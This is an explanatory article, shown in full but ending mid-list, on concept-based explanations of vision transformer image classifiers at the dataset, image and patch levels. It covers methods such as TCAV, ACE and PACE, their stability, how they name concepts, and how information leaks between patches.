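# Explaining image classifiers at three levels: concepts across a dataset, concept weights in an image, and concepts assigned to patches

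## What a concept explanation is and what its three levels are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as the species of a bird. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which turn the picture into long lists of numbers, transform those lists layer by layer, and compute a label from the result. The values that govern each step are set by training, not written by a programmer, so the label comes without a reason that a person could check. A concept explanation is one attempt to supply that reason by describing the classifier in terms of visual elements that recur across images, such as a petal texture, a headlight or a stretch of ocean behind a bird.

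A concept explanation can cover a collection of images (the dataset level), a single image (the image level), or a small square within an image (the patch level). The word "patch" comes from the vision transformer, a type of classifier that works on small squares from its first step. Following one photograph through this classifier shows what the three levels refer to.

### One photograph in a vision transformer

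One example is a photograph of a black-footed albatross, a dark brown seabird, gliding over the ocean. The species is one of 200 in CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of bird photographs on which researchers often test explanation methods. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which takes a network designed for language and gives it pieces of an image instead of words.

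The network takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers in total, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector called the patch embedding. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the original versions, this vector also has 768 entries. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each of the 196 positions. Without it, the network would have no information about where each patch belongs in the photograph.

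The network adds one more vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image and doesn't correspond to any patch. The 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers, and in each layer they exchange information by a mechanism called attention. For every vector, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares each vector's query with all 197 keys, converts the results into attention weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the values. One attention head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a query. ViT-Base runs 12 such heads in parallel in each layer, adds their combined output to the layer's input vectors, and then passes each vector separately through a small network.

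Attention lets a vision transformer combine information from patches however far apart they are. A patch showing a wing can take in information from a far corner of the sky in the first layer, whereas the early layers of a convolutional network, the older type of image classifier, combine only neighbouring pixels. Work on explanations still calls the vector at a patch's position after any layer a "patch embedding", even though it can include information from other patches.

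After the twelfth layer, the classification layer takes only the class token as input. It uses the token's 768 numbers to compute a score for each of the 200 bird species, and the species with the highest score becomes the label. Any information from the patches must therefore reach the class token through attention in the earlier layers. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) further trained a vision transformer of this size on CUB, and it labelled 84% of the test photographs correctly.

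### What a heatmap leaves out

A common way to explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "black-footed albatross" is a heatmap, which colours each region by how much it mattered to the label. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for making heatmaps, weights each internal feature by how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in it, then sums the weighted features at each location and keeps only the positive totals. Applying it to a vision transformer means dropping the class token, arranging the 196 patch scores in a 14 by 14 grid, and stretching the grid over the photograph.

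There is some doubt about how much even this establishes. Grad-CAM was developed for convolutional networks, and Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, audited 175 papers that apply it to vision transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that had explicitly made it. The omission matters because the adaptation requires choosing a layer, a type of internal feature and a way of averaging, and by their count a single ViT-Base allows well over 100 plausible heatmaps. For one photograph of a terrier, which the network labelled correctly, some of their maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the dog.

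Even if a good heatmap highlights the albatross's wing, we still don't know what about the wing mattered to the classifier. It could be the brown colour, the texture of the feathers, the long narrow shape, or the sharp edge against the water. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) make this their main complaint about heatmaps. They would rather have an explanation of the label "hornbill" that names the yellow beak as well as marking its place. A viewer might guess, but as *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) points out, what a person notices in the highlighted area may not be what the classifier responds to there.

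A test in the same paper illustrates this well. It used crops of visual elements that matter for the label "basketball", taken from pictures that the classifier had labelled as something else, including a balloon, a racket, a rugby ball and a wooden spoon. When the crops were pasted together into one image, the classifier labelled it "basketball". Pictures of quite different things can evidently contain evidence for the same class. A heatmap of a single basketball photograph could not reveal this, because it cannot connect a region in one image with a similar region in another.

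### Concepts, and two ways of getting them

Here, a concept is a recurring visual element that an explanation treats as one unit. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a function that assigns every image a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), which is broad enough to cover most methods. They divide the classifier into a first part h, which turns an image x into internal vectors, and a second part g, which turns those vectors into a prediction. Finding "brown feather" inside the classifier means finding an extractor e, a function from the internal vectors to a number between 0 and 1, such that e(h(x)) is high for images with brown feathers and low for the rest. In practice, the extractor is based on a geometric object in the space of vectors, which may be a direction, a cluster of nearby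 vectors, or a probability distribution with a centre and a spread.

Many methods find the direction or cluster without any labels, and a person then names it from the examples that fit it best. The name "brown feather" is that person's interpretation of the examples, so it can be wrong even when the cluster is real.

Methods also differ in whether the concepts take part in the prediction. In a built-in (or "ante-hoc") explanation, they do. The standard example is the concept bottleneck model, which first computes a score for each concept on a fixed list and then predicts the label from those scores alone. A user can correct a wrong score and see how the label changes. However, this approach requires building and training a new classifier, usually on images with concept annotations, and may reduce accuracy. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) lists accuracies on CUB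 of 80% for an unconstrained network and 65% for a standard concept bottleneck model, though a variant that uses no human concept labels also reaches 80%.

A post-hoc explanation leaves the trained classifier unchanged and looks for concepts in its internal vectors. This is useful if the classifier is already in use or is too expensive to retrain. The standing objection is that such explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what the classifier does. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* that post-hoc methods often lack faithfulness, and give this as a reason to build concepts into the classifier. Kůr and colleagues show one way a mismatch can arise. Many post-hoc methods compress the internal vectors into concept scores and then rebuild the vectors from those scores. The concept contributions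 these methods report describe the prediction made from the rebuilt vectors, which may differ from the original prediction.

Building concepts into a model does not guarantee faithful explanations either. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) cites several findings that the concept scores in concept bottleneck models carry extra information about the label. If so, a score for "brown feather" reflects more than brown feathers. It seems that faithfulness needs to be tested whether or not the concepts are built in, and that a claim of faithfulness means little without the name of the test.

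### The three levels on one photograph

Explanations differ in scope, or how much they cover. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a range from local explanations, which cover the prediction for one sample, to global ones, which cover the model's overall behaviour. *Show and Tell* (2025) classes heatmaps as local and concept explanations as global. The three-level scheme instead uses concepts at every scope.

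Dataset-level concepts describe what recurs across the images, and each has one definition that all images share. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) presents PACE, the method that first made all three levels an explicit requirement. For the black-footed albatross, the paper reports three leading concepts, which it names ocean background, brown feather and long wing. The first shows something that no single heatmap could, which is that the classifier's internal vectors group stretches of sea together and that this group is prominent for the species, even though water is not part of the bird.

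At the image level, an explanation gives each concept one weight for how much of it is in the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 110 of the 196 patches in our photograph belong to ocean background, 60 to brown feather and 26 to long wing. If every patch counts equally, the image-level weights are 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. A photograph of the same species sitting on a beach would have different weights on these three concepts, and perhaps a large weight on a fourth.

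These weights measure how present a concept is in an image, not its importance, which is how much the prediction depends on the concept. The sea fills more than half of our photograph and has a weight of 0.56, but the classifier might ignore it entirely or rely on it so heavily that it would mislabel an albatross on land.

The patch level shows where each concept appears in an image. Each patch receives a patch-level assignment, the degree to which it belongs to each concept. Degrees are more sensible than a single choice because a patch in the middle of the wing shows brown feathers and is also part of a long wing. The result resembles a heatmap, except that every region is also linked to a concept that appears in other photographs.

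This level is also the hardest to explain for vision transformers. Elisha and colleagues draw a map for each concept when the classifier is a convolutional network, but for vision transformers they give only class-level summaries and leave localisation as an open problem. The difficulty comes from attention, which can spread information until, as *Keeping Parts Honest* notes, a single token reflects much of the image.

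### Two other things called levels

The literature also uses "level" for degrees of abstraction. For example, "dog" is more abstract than "border collie". Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) study hierarchies of this kind in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents an internal vector using a few active features from a much larger set, and each feature is a candidate concept. Grandien and colleagues compared six kinds of sparse autoencoder. For most of them, they linked a general feature to a specific one when the specific feature was seldom active without the general one. One hierarchy ran from birds to chickens, and from chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. It also placed angels under birds, presumably because of the wings. Most of the hierarchies had only two tiers.

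For two of the three image networks, the study used one vector for each whole photograph. For the third, it used patch vectors, and the broad trends stayed the same. The hierarchy of birds and chickens came from one of the first two networks, so it has several levels of abstraction but no patch level. Abstraction and scope can therefore vary independently. A step down in abstraction replaces a concept with a narrower one, such as "bird" with "chicken". In a step down in scope, the concept stays the same and we examine a smaller area. For both "bird" and "albatross", we can ask whether the concept recurs across the dataset, how much of it one photograph contains, and which patches contain it.

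A paper's title doesn't reliably show which sense of "level" is meant. The "multi-level concept hierarchies" in the subtitle of *Digging Deeper* run from an ingredient such as apple to a variant such as red apple, and don't involve patches. Some designs combine the two senses. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) looks for high-level concepts in the whole image, then divides it into patches and looks for low-level concepts in each one as if it were a separate image. Its low-level concepts are therefore both finer in detail and smaller in area. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) distinguishes its approach from this kind of design. It splits "contains vegetables" into "contains onions" and "contains carrots" regardless of where the vegetables are in the kitchen.

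The remaining sense of "level" is a layer of the network. Dorszewski and colleagues attached words to individual neurons in all 12 layers of four vision transformers, using a list of 20,000 common English words and 113,305 images. Colours dominated the first layer, where 19 neurons in one network were labelled "green". They were almost absent from the last layer, where objects, animals and plants were far more common. This progression is from simple to complex rather than from general to specific, since green is a simpler concept than elephant but not a broader category that includes it. Layers also don't correspond to the scope of an explanation, which can be a dataset, an image or a patch. Each of the 12 layers has its own 196 patch embeddings and its own class token, so an explanation at any of these three levels requires first choosing which layer to take the vectors from. Elisha and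 colleagues chose the sixth layer for vision transformers, as a compromise between spatial detail and meaning.

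## Concepts shared across a dataset

A dataset-level concept scores every patch of every image by the same rule, c(e; ω), where e is the patch's vector at the chosen layer and ω are the rule's parameters. Two patches from different images count as instances of the same concept if c is high for both.

The rule measures presence, not importance. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, likewise treats extracting concepts and estimating their importance as two separate phases.

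### Directions, clusters, factors and Gaussians

Methods differ in what ω contains, and this affects which patches they group together. Suppose a patch's vector had only two entries, one for how blue the patch is and one for how rippled it is. A patch of calm sea might have the vector (2, 0), and a patch of rough sea (2, 9).

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents a concept as a direction, using a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To define the concept of stripes, a user collects pictures of striped things (30 were enough in some experiments) and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their internal vectors, and the concept is the vector v at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side. The rule is then c = v·e. If v is (1, 0) in the toy case, calm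 and rough sea both score 2, so they show the concept equally, however much they differ otherwise. To measure a concept's importance to a class, TCAV reports the fraction of all the class's images whose class score would rise if their internal vectors moved slightly along v.

Kim and colleagues learned v from the activations of a whole image, with separate weights for each position. The same feature can therefore count differently in different parts of the image, which complicates comparing patches. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) found that directions learned this way for "building" often responded to an upper corner of the image, possibly because they were detecting sky. The effect was much weaker with the same weights at every position, which are also needed to treat patches in different places alike.

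*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) represents a concept as a cluster and needs no labelled examples. Its method, ACE, takes 50 photographs of one class and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which are irregular regions of similar pixels. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image and passes it through the classifier to get a vector. ACE then uses k-means to group the segments by the distance between their vectors, and discards those far from the centre of their group. Two segments show the same concept if they have the same nearest centre. Calm and rough sea are 9 units apart in the toy case, so a centre close to either one would separate them. Since each segment goes through the network by itself, its vector contains nothing from the rest of the photograph, unlike a patch embedding in a vision transformer.

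Matrix factorisation allows a patch to contain several concepts at once. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders as versions of one problem. The internal vectors form the rows of a matrix A, and the problem is to find matrices Z and D such that A ≈ ZDᵀ. Each column of D is a concept, and each row of Z lists how much of every concept one vector contains. Clustering is the special case in which each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the concepts are blue (1, 0) and rippled (0, 1), a patch of calm sea is 2 parts blue, and a patch of rough sea is 2 parts blue plus 9 parts rippled.

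PACE, the method of Wang and colleagues, represents each concept as a Gaussian with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k. How well a vector e fits a concept depends on its squared distance from the mean in units of the concept's own spread, (e − μ_k)ᵀΣ_k⁻¹(e − μ_k). If the sea concept has mean (2, 4.5) and a variance of 1 for blueness and 81 for ripples, calm and rough sea are each half a standard deviation from the mean, and both fit well. With a variance of 1 for both features, they would be 4.5 standard deviations away and neither would fit. A Gaussian can capture that sea patches vary a lot in their ripples and little in their colour, whereas k-means uses the same plain distance for every concept.

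### Concepts for one class and concepts for all of them

ACE runs separately for each class. It may find one cluster of wheels in the police van images and another in the sports car images, but it does not link the two. The number of concepts also grows with the number of classes. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, looks for 10 concepts per class by default. That would give 2,000 concepts for the 200 bird species in CUB, compared with the 100 that PACE uses for the whole dataset.

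Whether the patches come from one class or from all classes affects what can become a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van. ACE discards it as an outlier, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe police vans. In a pool of all classes, the same grass would be grouped with the grass behind cows and golf balls, and could form a large cluster. But in that pool, a mark found on only one species of bird could get lost among a million other patches.

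TCAV falls in between, since its direction for "striped" doesn't depend on any class but its importance score does. Class-level concepts can also be pooled afterwards. *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (2023) runs ACE on each class and then applies k-means again to the cluster centres from all classes, so that similar concepts, such as wheels from different classes, can merge. However, this can't recover anything that ACE discarded in the first round. The 2026 method of Elisha and colleagues still finds concepts class by class, and computes each one's direction as the mean vector of its examples minus the mean vector of examples of other concepts.

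### How a concept gets its name

In TCAV, a person first names a concept, such as cars, and supplies pictures of it. The resulting direction may instead capture something that often appears with cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested for this problem with 148 kinds of object. For "horse", they trained a linear classifier on the internal vectors of 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected images without horses that this classifier had wrongly classified as containing them, and trained a second classifier using those images in place of the horse images.

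Across the 148 objects, the second classifiers recognised the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. The paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the overlap may be legitimate, since an animal mistaken for a horse probably looks like one. But the images that best fitted "car" were full of roads, buildings and vegetation, so an explanation that names "car" may be describing a street. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that researchers rarely question a direction they named themselves.

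ACE and PACE find concepts before anyone names them. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which one didn't belong. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. In another test, participants described a cluster in one word, and on average only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People seem able to agree that a group of segments belongs together without agreeing on what it is, and an explanation that gives a single name hides this disagreement.

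PACE shows each bird concept, such as "ocean background", through the five patches nearest to μ_k. CUB has 5,994 training photographs, or about 1.17 million patches. If these were divided equally among the 100 concepts, a reader would judge each concept by five of its roughly 11,700 patches.

Those squares may not be typical. In a Gaussian with 768 dimensions, nearly all the points lie about √768 ≈ 28 standard deviations from the mean. The patches nearest to μ_k are therefore unusual members of the concept, and probably cleaner ones. One remedy, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues credit to Fong and Vedaldi, is to show examples from the whole range of fit instead of only the best. The name "ocean background" would be better supported if examples with a middling fit also showed water.

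### How the choice of images changes the explanation

Methods that start from named concepts need a "probe dataset", a collection of images in which people have marked the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They used three methods to explain a convolutional network that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene, applying each method once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images).

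The explanations differed widely between the two datasets. One method predicts the classifier's output from the concepts marked in each image. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method labels individual neurons with concepts, and 60 of the 123 neurons tested got very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other. For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned a direction for each of 32 concepts in each dataset. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although each detected the concept well in its own dataset.

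They suspect that the cause is the datasets' contents. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The fitting procedure may also contribute. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that when there are far more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate its training images perfectly, and different training procedures can reach noticeably different solutions. Two dissimilar directions might then both be usable for detecting the same thing. Even so, someone who reads only one of the explanations cannot know that the other exists.

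The concepts used to explain a class can be harder to learn than the class itself, which casts doubt on the lists of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could learn to detect each concept and each scene, and the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom", so the network may well recognise bathrooms without first recognising any of these.

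In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) responded with a method that reduces a concept's importance when the evidence for it is weak. They repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal on 50 kinds of scene, giving each concept an importance between 0 and 1 according to its rank. Changing the dataset shifted importance by an average of 0.41 for TCAV and 0.19 for their method. The average shifts were 0.32 and 0.33 for two other methods that also recognise concepts with a separate image-and-text model but ignore uncertainty.

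The reference method uses the human annotations directly and so makes no errors in detecting concepts, yet it also shifted by 0.41. Better detection alone therefore won't solve the problem, because much of it comes from which concepts the images contain and how often. The proposed method reduces the problem partly by giving almost no importance to concepts that are rare or missing in the probe dataset. This is sensible, but a low score may then mean either that the concept is unimportant or that the dataset had too few examples of it.

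Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. PACE meets this recommendation because it learns its concepts from the classifier's training images, but it can only find concepts that those images contain.

### How many concepts there should be

All of these discovery methods require someone to set the number of concepts, K, either directly or through the settings. Wang and colleagues want K to be small, which they call parsimony. They distinguish this from sparsity, which means that each image uses only a few of the K concepts. They illustrate the difference with two toy datasets, each with three images whose vectors are e₁, e₂ and e₃.

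One dataset has four concepts. The first three are e₁, e₂ and e₃, and the fourth is their average. The images have weights (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Three quarters of the weights are zero, so the explanation is sparse, but the fourth concept is redundant, so the set isn't parsimonious. The other dataset has three concepts, which are halfway between e₁ and e₂, between e₁ and e₃, and between e₂ and e₃. The images have weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). No concept is redundant, but each image has nonzero weights for two of the three, so the explanation is parsimonious but not sparse.

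The fourth concept in the first dataset is redundant because no image uses it. It also lies at the average of the other concepts, but that alone would not make it redundant, since a real dataset could have a dense group of patches there that needs a separate concept.

Wang and colleagues set K, the number of concepts, to 100. They report that smaller values missed significant concepts in preliminary trials and larger ones produced redundant concepts, and that 100 matched earlier work and allowed a fair comparison with a factorisation method. These are practical reasons, and they don't show that 100 is the smallest number that works. For example, they built one dataset from four colours on a black background and still used 100 concepts, about 25 times the number of colours they meant to recover. The explanations of individual images were nevertheless very sparse, with 97% of an image's weights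 close to zero on average. They name the fixed K as a limitation and suggest a version that finds the number automatically.

People seem to prefer explanations with fewer concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 participants to mark which concepts were present in a photograph. Participants found 72% of those present when the list had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32. When they could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones were more accurate, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. These results support sparsity (few concepts per image) more than a small K (few concepts in the whole set), because a reader of one explanation sees only the concepts in that image. A small K matters to someone who wants to inspect the whole set. Fel and colleagues learned 16,000 concepts from a single vision transformer, which is probably too many for anyone to read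 through.

### Whether a second run finds the same concepts

If a method finds different concepts each time it runs, it is hard to attribute any of them to the classifier. In TCAV, the variation comes from the random comparison images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild conditions that the variance of the concept's direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Experiments on several networks, including a vision transformer, supported this result.

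The importance score doesn't always become more stable as random images are added. It counts the images that respond positively to the concept, and a tiny change in the concept's direction can flip the sign of a response that is almost zero. In most of the experiments, the variance of the score levelled off even as more random images were added. Averaging the score over separate runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

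For discovered concepts, the most direct evidence comes from Fel and colleagues. They trained several methods four times each on the patch vectors of DINOv2, a large vision transformer, changing only the random seed between runs. They found the best pairing of concepts between runs and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. The table gives this average for four methods, along with the share of variation in the vectors that each method reproduced. The last column comes from a separate test on collages of four objects, where the method had to recover a concept for each kind of object.

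| Method | Variation reproduced | Similarity between runs | Accuracy on known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 90% | 0.54 | 81% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 67% | 0.93 | 83% |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89% | 0.93 | 94% |

An average similarity of about 0.5 could mean that roughly half the concepts survive retraining and the other half are new, as Fel and colleagues read it, or that every concept turned by about 57 degrees. Either way, someone who named the concepts from one run would have to name them again after the next. In their example of the class "rabbit", the second most important concept had a similarity of only 0.58 to its closest match in another run.

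The relaxed archetypal autoencoder was designed to be more stable, and requires each concept to stay close to a weighted average of real vectors. It was about as stable as the factorisations and reproduced far more of the variation. But stability doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right concepts. Convex factorisation was the most stable method compared, yet it did worse on the collages than the unstable autoencoder. Both collage scores are less impressive than they look, because the sets contained 9 to 20 kinds of object, and always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time.

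Wang and colleagues also report "stability" for PACE, but they measure it by comparing the concept weights of an image with those of an altered copy, using the same 100 Gaussians for both. This does not test whether a second training run would produce the same Gaussians.

### A concept that helps in half the images

Averaging a concept's effect over a dataset can hide that effect, even when the concept is stable and well named. Suppose we have 100 photographs of albatrosses, 50 in flight and 50 on a nest. Moving a photograph's internal vector slightly towards "ocean background" raises the albatross score at a rate of 2 for the birds in flight and lowers it at a rate of 2 for those on a nest. The concept affects the score in all 100 photographs, but its average effect is zero.

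TCAV leads to the same conclusion. Half the responses are positive, so the score is 0.5, which is also the value expected for a direction with no consistent effect. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and accept a concept only if a statistical test rules out an average score of 0.5. Ocean background would fail this test, and so would a concept the classifier ignores. The average size of the responses, regardless of sign, would distinguish the two, since it is 2 for ocean background and close to 0 for the ignored concept.

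Counting signs also ignores the size of each response, so many small responses can outweigh a few large ones. If the response were +0.1 in 90 photographs and −5 in the other 10, the TCAV score would be 0.9, which suggests that the concept supports the class, even though the average response would be −0.41.

Responses can cancel in some layers but not in others. The response of an image x is S(x) = ∇h(f(x))·v, where f(x) is its internal vector and h computes the class score from that vector. Just before the classification layer, h is linear, so its gradient is the same for every image. All the responses are therefore equal, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In earlier layers the gradient varies from image to image, because the effect of the sea can depend on whether the bird is flying or sitting. To see that dependence, we have to keep each photograph's response separate instead of reducing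 the class to one number.

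## Assigning patches to concepts

In the albatross photograph, each of the 196 patches has one score for ocean background, one for brown feather and one for long wing. Turning these scores into a map requires deciding whether a patch belongs to one concept or several.

### Hard and soft assignment

Hard assignment gives each patch only the concept that fits it best. k-means does this, and its assignments don't show how close the second-best concept was. The resulting map shows each of the 196 patches in one colour, like a coarse segmentation of the photograph.

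Soft assignment gives each patch a degree for every concept. In a made-up example, a patch at the edge of the wing is 0.6 brown feather, 0.3 long wing and 0.1 ocean background. The degrees for each concept form a 14 by 14 greyscale map, and if each patch's degrees sum to one, the maps add up to one at every patch. Keeping only the largest degree at each patch turns a soft assignment into a hard one.

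The degrees mean different things in different methods, even though the maps look the same. In matrix factorisation they are amounts, so a patch can contain two concepts at once. In PACE, the method of Wang and colleagues, each patch comes from exactly one Gaussian, and the degree φ_mjk is the estimated probability that this Gaussian is concept k. A degree of 0.6 for brown feather means an estimated 60% probability that the patch is a brown-feather patch, not that feathers make up 60% of it.

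A mixture of Gaussians can also produce soft assignments that are almost hard. If two concepts are equally common and have the same spread, the odds between them are exp(D/2), where D is the difference between the patch's squared distances to the two means. In 768 dimensions, a difference of 20 is under 3% of a typical squared distance, but it gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. A degree of 0.9999 is therefore weak evidence that a person would find the patch clear-cut.

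Methods that represent concepts as directions have a different problem: the concepts don't compete. A patch can score high on several directions or on none, so a hard map requires a threshold. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, measured how well any threshold could work, using images in which people had outlined the concepts. In a language model that also accepts images, only about 40% of the patches inside an outline scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without the concept, even at the best layer. A threshold strict enough to avoid marking absent concepts therefore misses most of the region. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the maps for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog. The scores were most useful for detecting whether a concept was anywhere in the image, using a threshold that only the top 5% to 10%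 of patches inside the outlines passed.

Stretching the grid over the photograph adds error. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that compares parts of an image with parts of its training images. In the enlarged map, the classifier appears to be comparing tree branches, but the comparison also includes the bird.

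### From a match to evidence

An accurate map can show that the embedding at some position matches "brown feather". Readers usually conclude that the classifier found evidence of brown feathers in that patch, but this follows only if the embedding describes that patch and the classifier uses the embedding.

Attention mixes information between patches in every layer, so an embedding probably does not describe only its own patch. In cross-patch leakage, information from elsewhere in the image ends up at a patch's position, and an explanation attributes it to that patch. For example, if species with black beaks usually have black legs, the network may store the colour of the beak at the legs.

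In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026), Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues tested for leakage between parts of the same object. They divided each bird in the CUB dataset into parts and trained a linear classifier to predict attributes, such as a hooked bill or a blue wing, from the vector of one part. Their part specificity score is the mean average precision of predictions from the part that the attribute describes, minus the average for the other parts. With the vision transformer DINOv3, the difference was only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. A vector from the wing predicted attributes of the bill almost as well as a vector from the head did.

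This could be because the wings and heads of real birds often have related colours. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with attention restricted so that each part could exchange information only with itself. Specificity rose to 0.070, even though the birds and the correlations between their parts were the same. On photographs of faces, where features such as a hat and a smile are less closely related, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. All seven networks that allowed the comparison had higher specificity with restricted attention.

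They also used chest X-rays, where leakage could have more serious consequences. A model might detect a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. For a vision transformer trained on X-rays, the part of the image that best predicted a finding overlapped the region marked by radiologists in 53% of cases, and in 62% when each part was encoded alone. For collapsed lung, the figure rose from 40% to 90%. Any overlap counted as a success, so this is a lenient measure of localisation.

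Soft assignment can reintroduce leakage. Aniraj and colleagues built a two-stage model that first assigns patches to parts and then encodes each part separately. With soft assignments in the second stage, the overlap on X-rays was 28%, compared with 58% for a model with no second stage. Hard assignments gave 56%. The best result, 76%, came from using hard assignments to make predictions and soft ones only to compute the training updates. In the soft version, patches with small degrees still contribute to the prediction, which is the more likely cause of its low overlap. Aniraj and colleagues instead attribute it to updates that cross the boundaries between parts, but the best version used such updates too.

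### Patches that store the whole image

In some networks, a few patch embeddings describe the whole image better than they describe their own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found them in the largest version of DINOv2, where about 2% of patch embeddings had a much larger norm (length) than the rest. These embeddings appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly in uniform background areas where a patch closely resembles its neighbours.

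To find out what the long vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one patch vector picked at random from each image. On CUB, the classifier identified the bird species with 84.9% accuracy from a long vector and 18.6% from an ordinary one, compared with 91.3% from the class token. Long vectors contained less information about the patch itself. A linear classifier located an ordinary patch in the grid 41.7% of the time and a long-vector patch 22.8% of the time, and long vectors also gave poorer reconstructions of the patch's pixels. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches with little information of their own to store global information. In a concept explanation, a patch of empty sky might therefore match a concept that describes the bird.

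They added registers, which are extra vectors that don't correspond to any patch and that the network can use for storage. After training with registers, the long vectors disappeared. Later results suggest that this 2023 fix removed a symptom of a wider problem.

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) compared each patch vector with the class token by cosine similarity. In a vision transformer trained with image labels, the most similar patch lay inside the box around the main object in only 42.7% of images. Adding registers lowered this to 41.5%. The figure for a convolutional network was 68.4%, using the average of all positions in place of the class token. Deleting more than half of the patches from the input images, starting with the most similar, did not reduce the transformer's accuracy, whereas deleting the least similar 70% reduced it by up to 60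 points. Shi and colleagues think this happens because information about the object spreads into the background. Confining attention in every layer to small windows raised the share of most similar patches inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8% in a smaller network, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the spread of information seems to contribute to these networks' accuracy.

### Encoding each region alone

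These experiments establish that leaked information is present, but a classifier could in principle ignore it. In November 2026, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, in *Keeping Parts Honest*, published a test of whether classifiers depend on it. Their "isolation audit" applies to any classifier that explains a decision through regions R₁ to R_N and reports an amount of evidence e_n(x) for each region of image x. It has four steps:

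1. Run the classifier as usual and record its accuracy.
2. Keep the same weights, but encode each region alone. Its patches go through all the layers with the class token and any registers, while the other patches are absent from the sequence. Record the accuracy again.
3. Retrain the last layers and the classification layer under the same restriction, to find out how well the design can work without leakage.
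4. Return to the pixels and make two altered copies of the image for each region. In x_n, only the region remains. In x₋ₙ, only the region is missing. The missing pixels become the image's mean colour, a blurred copy or noise.

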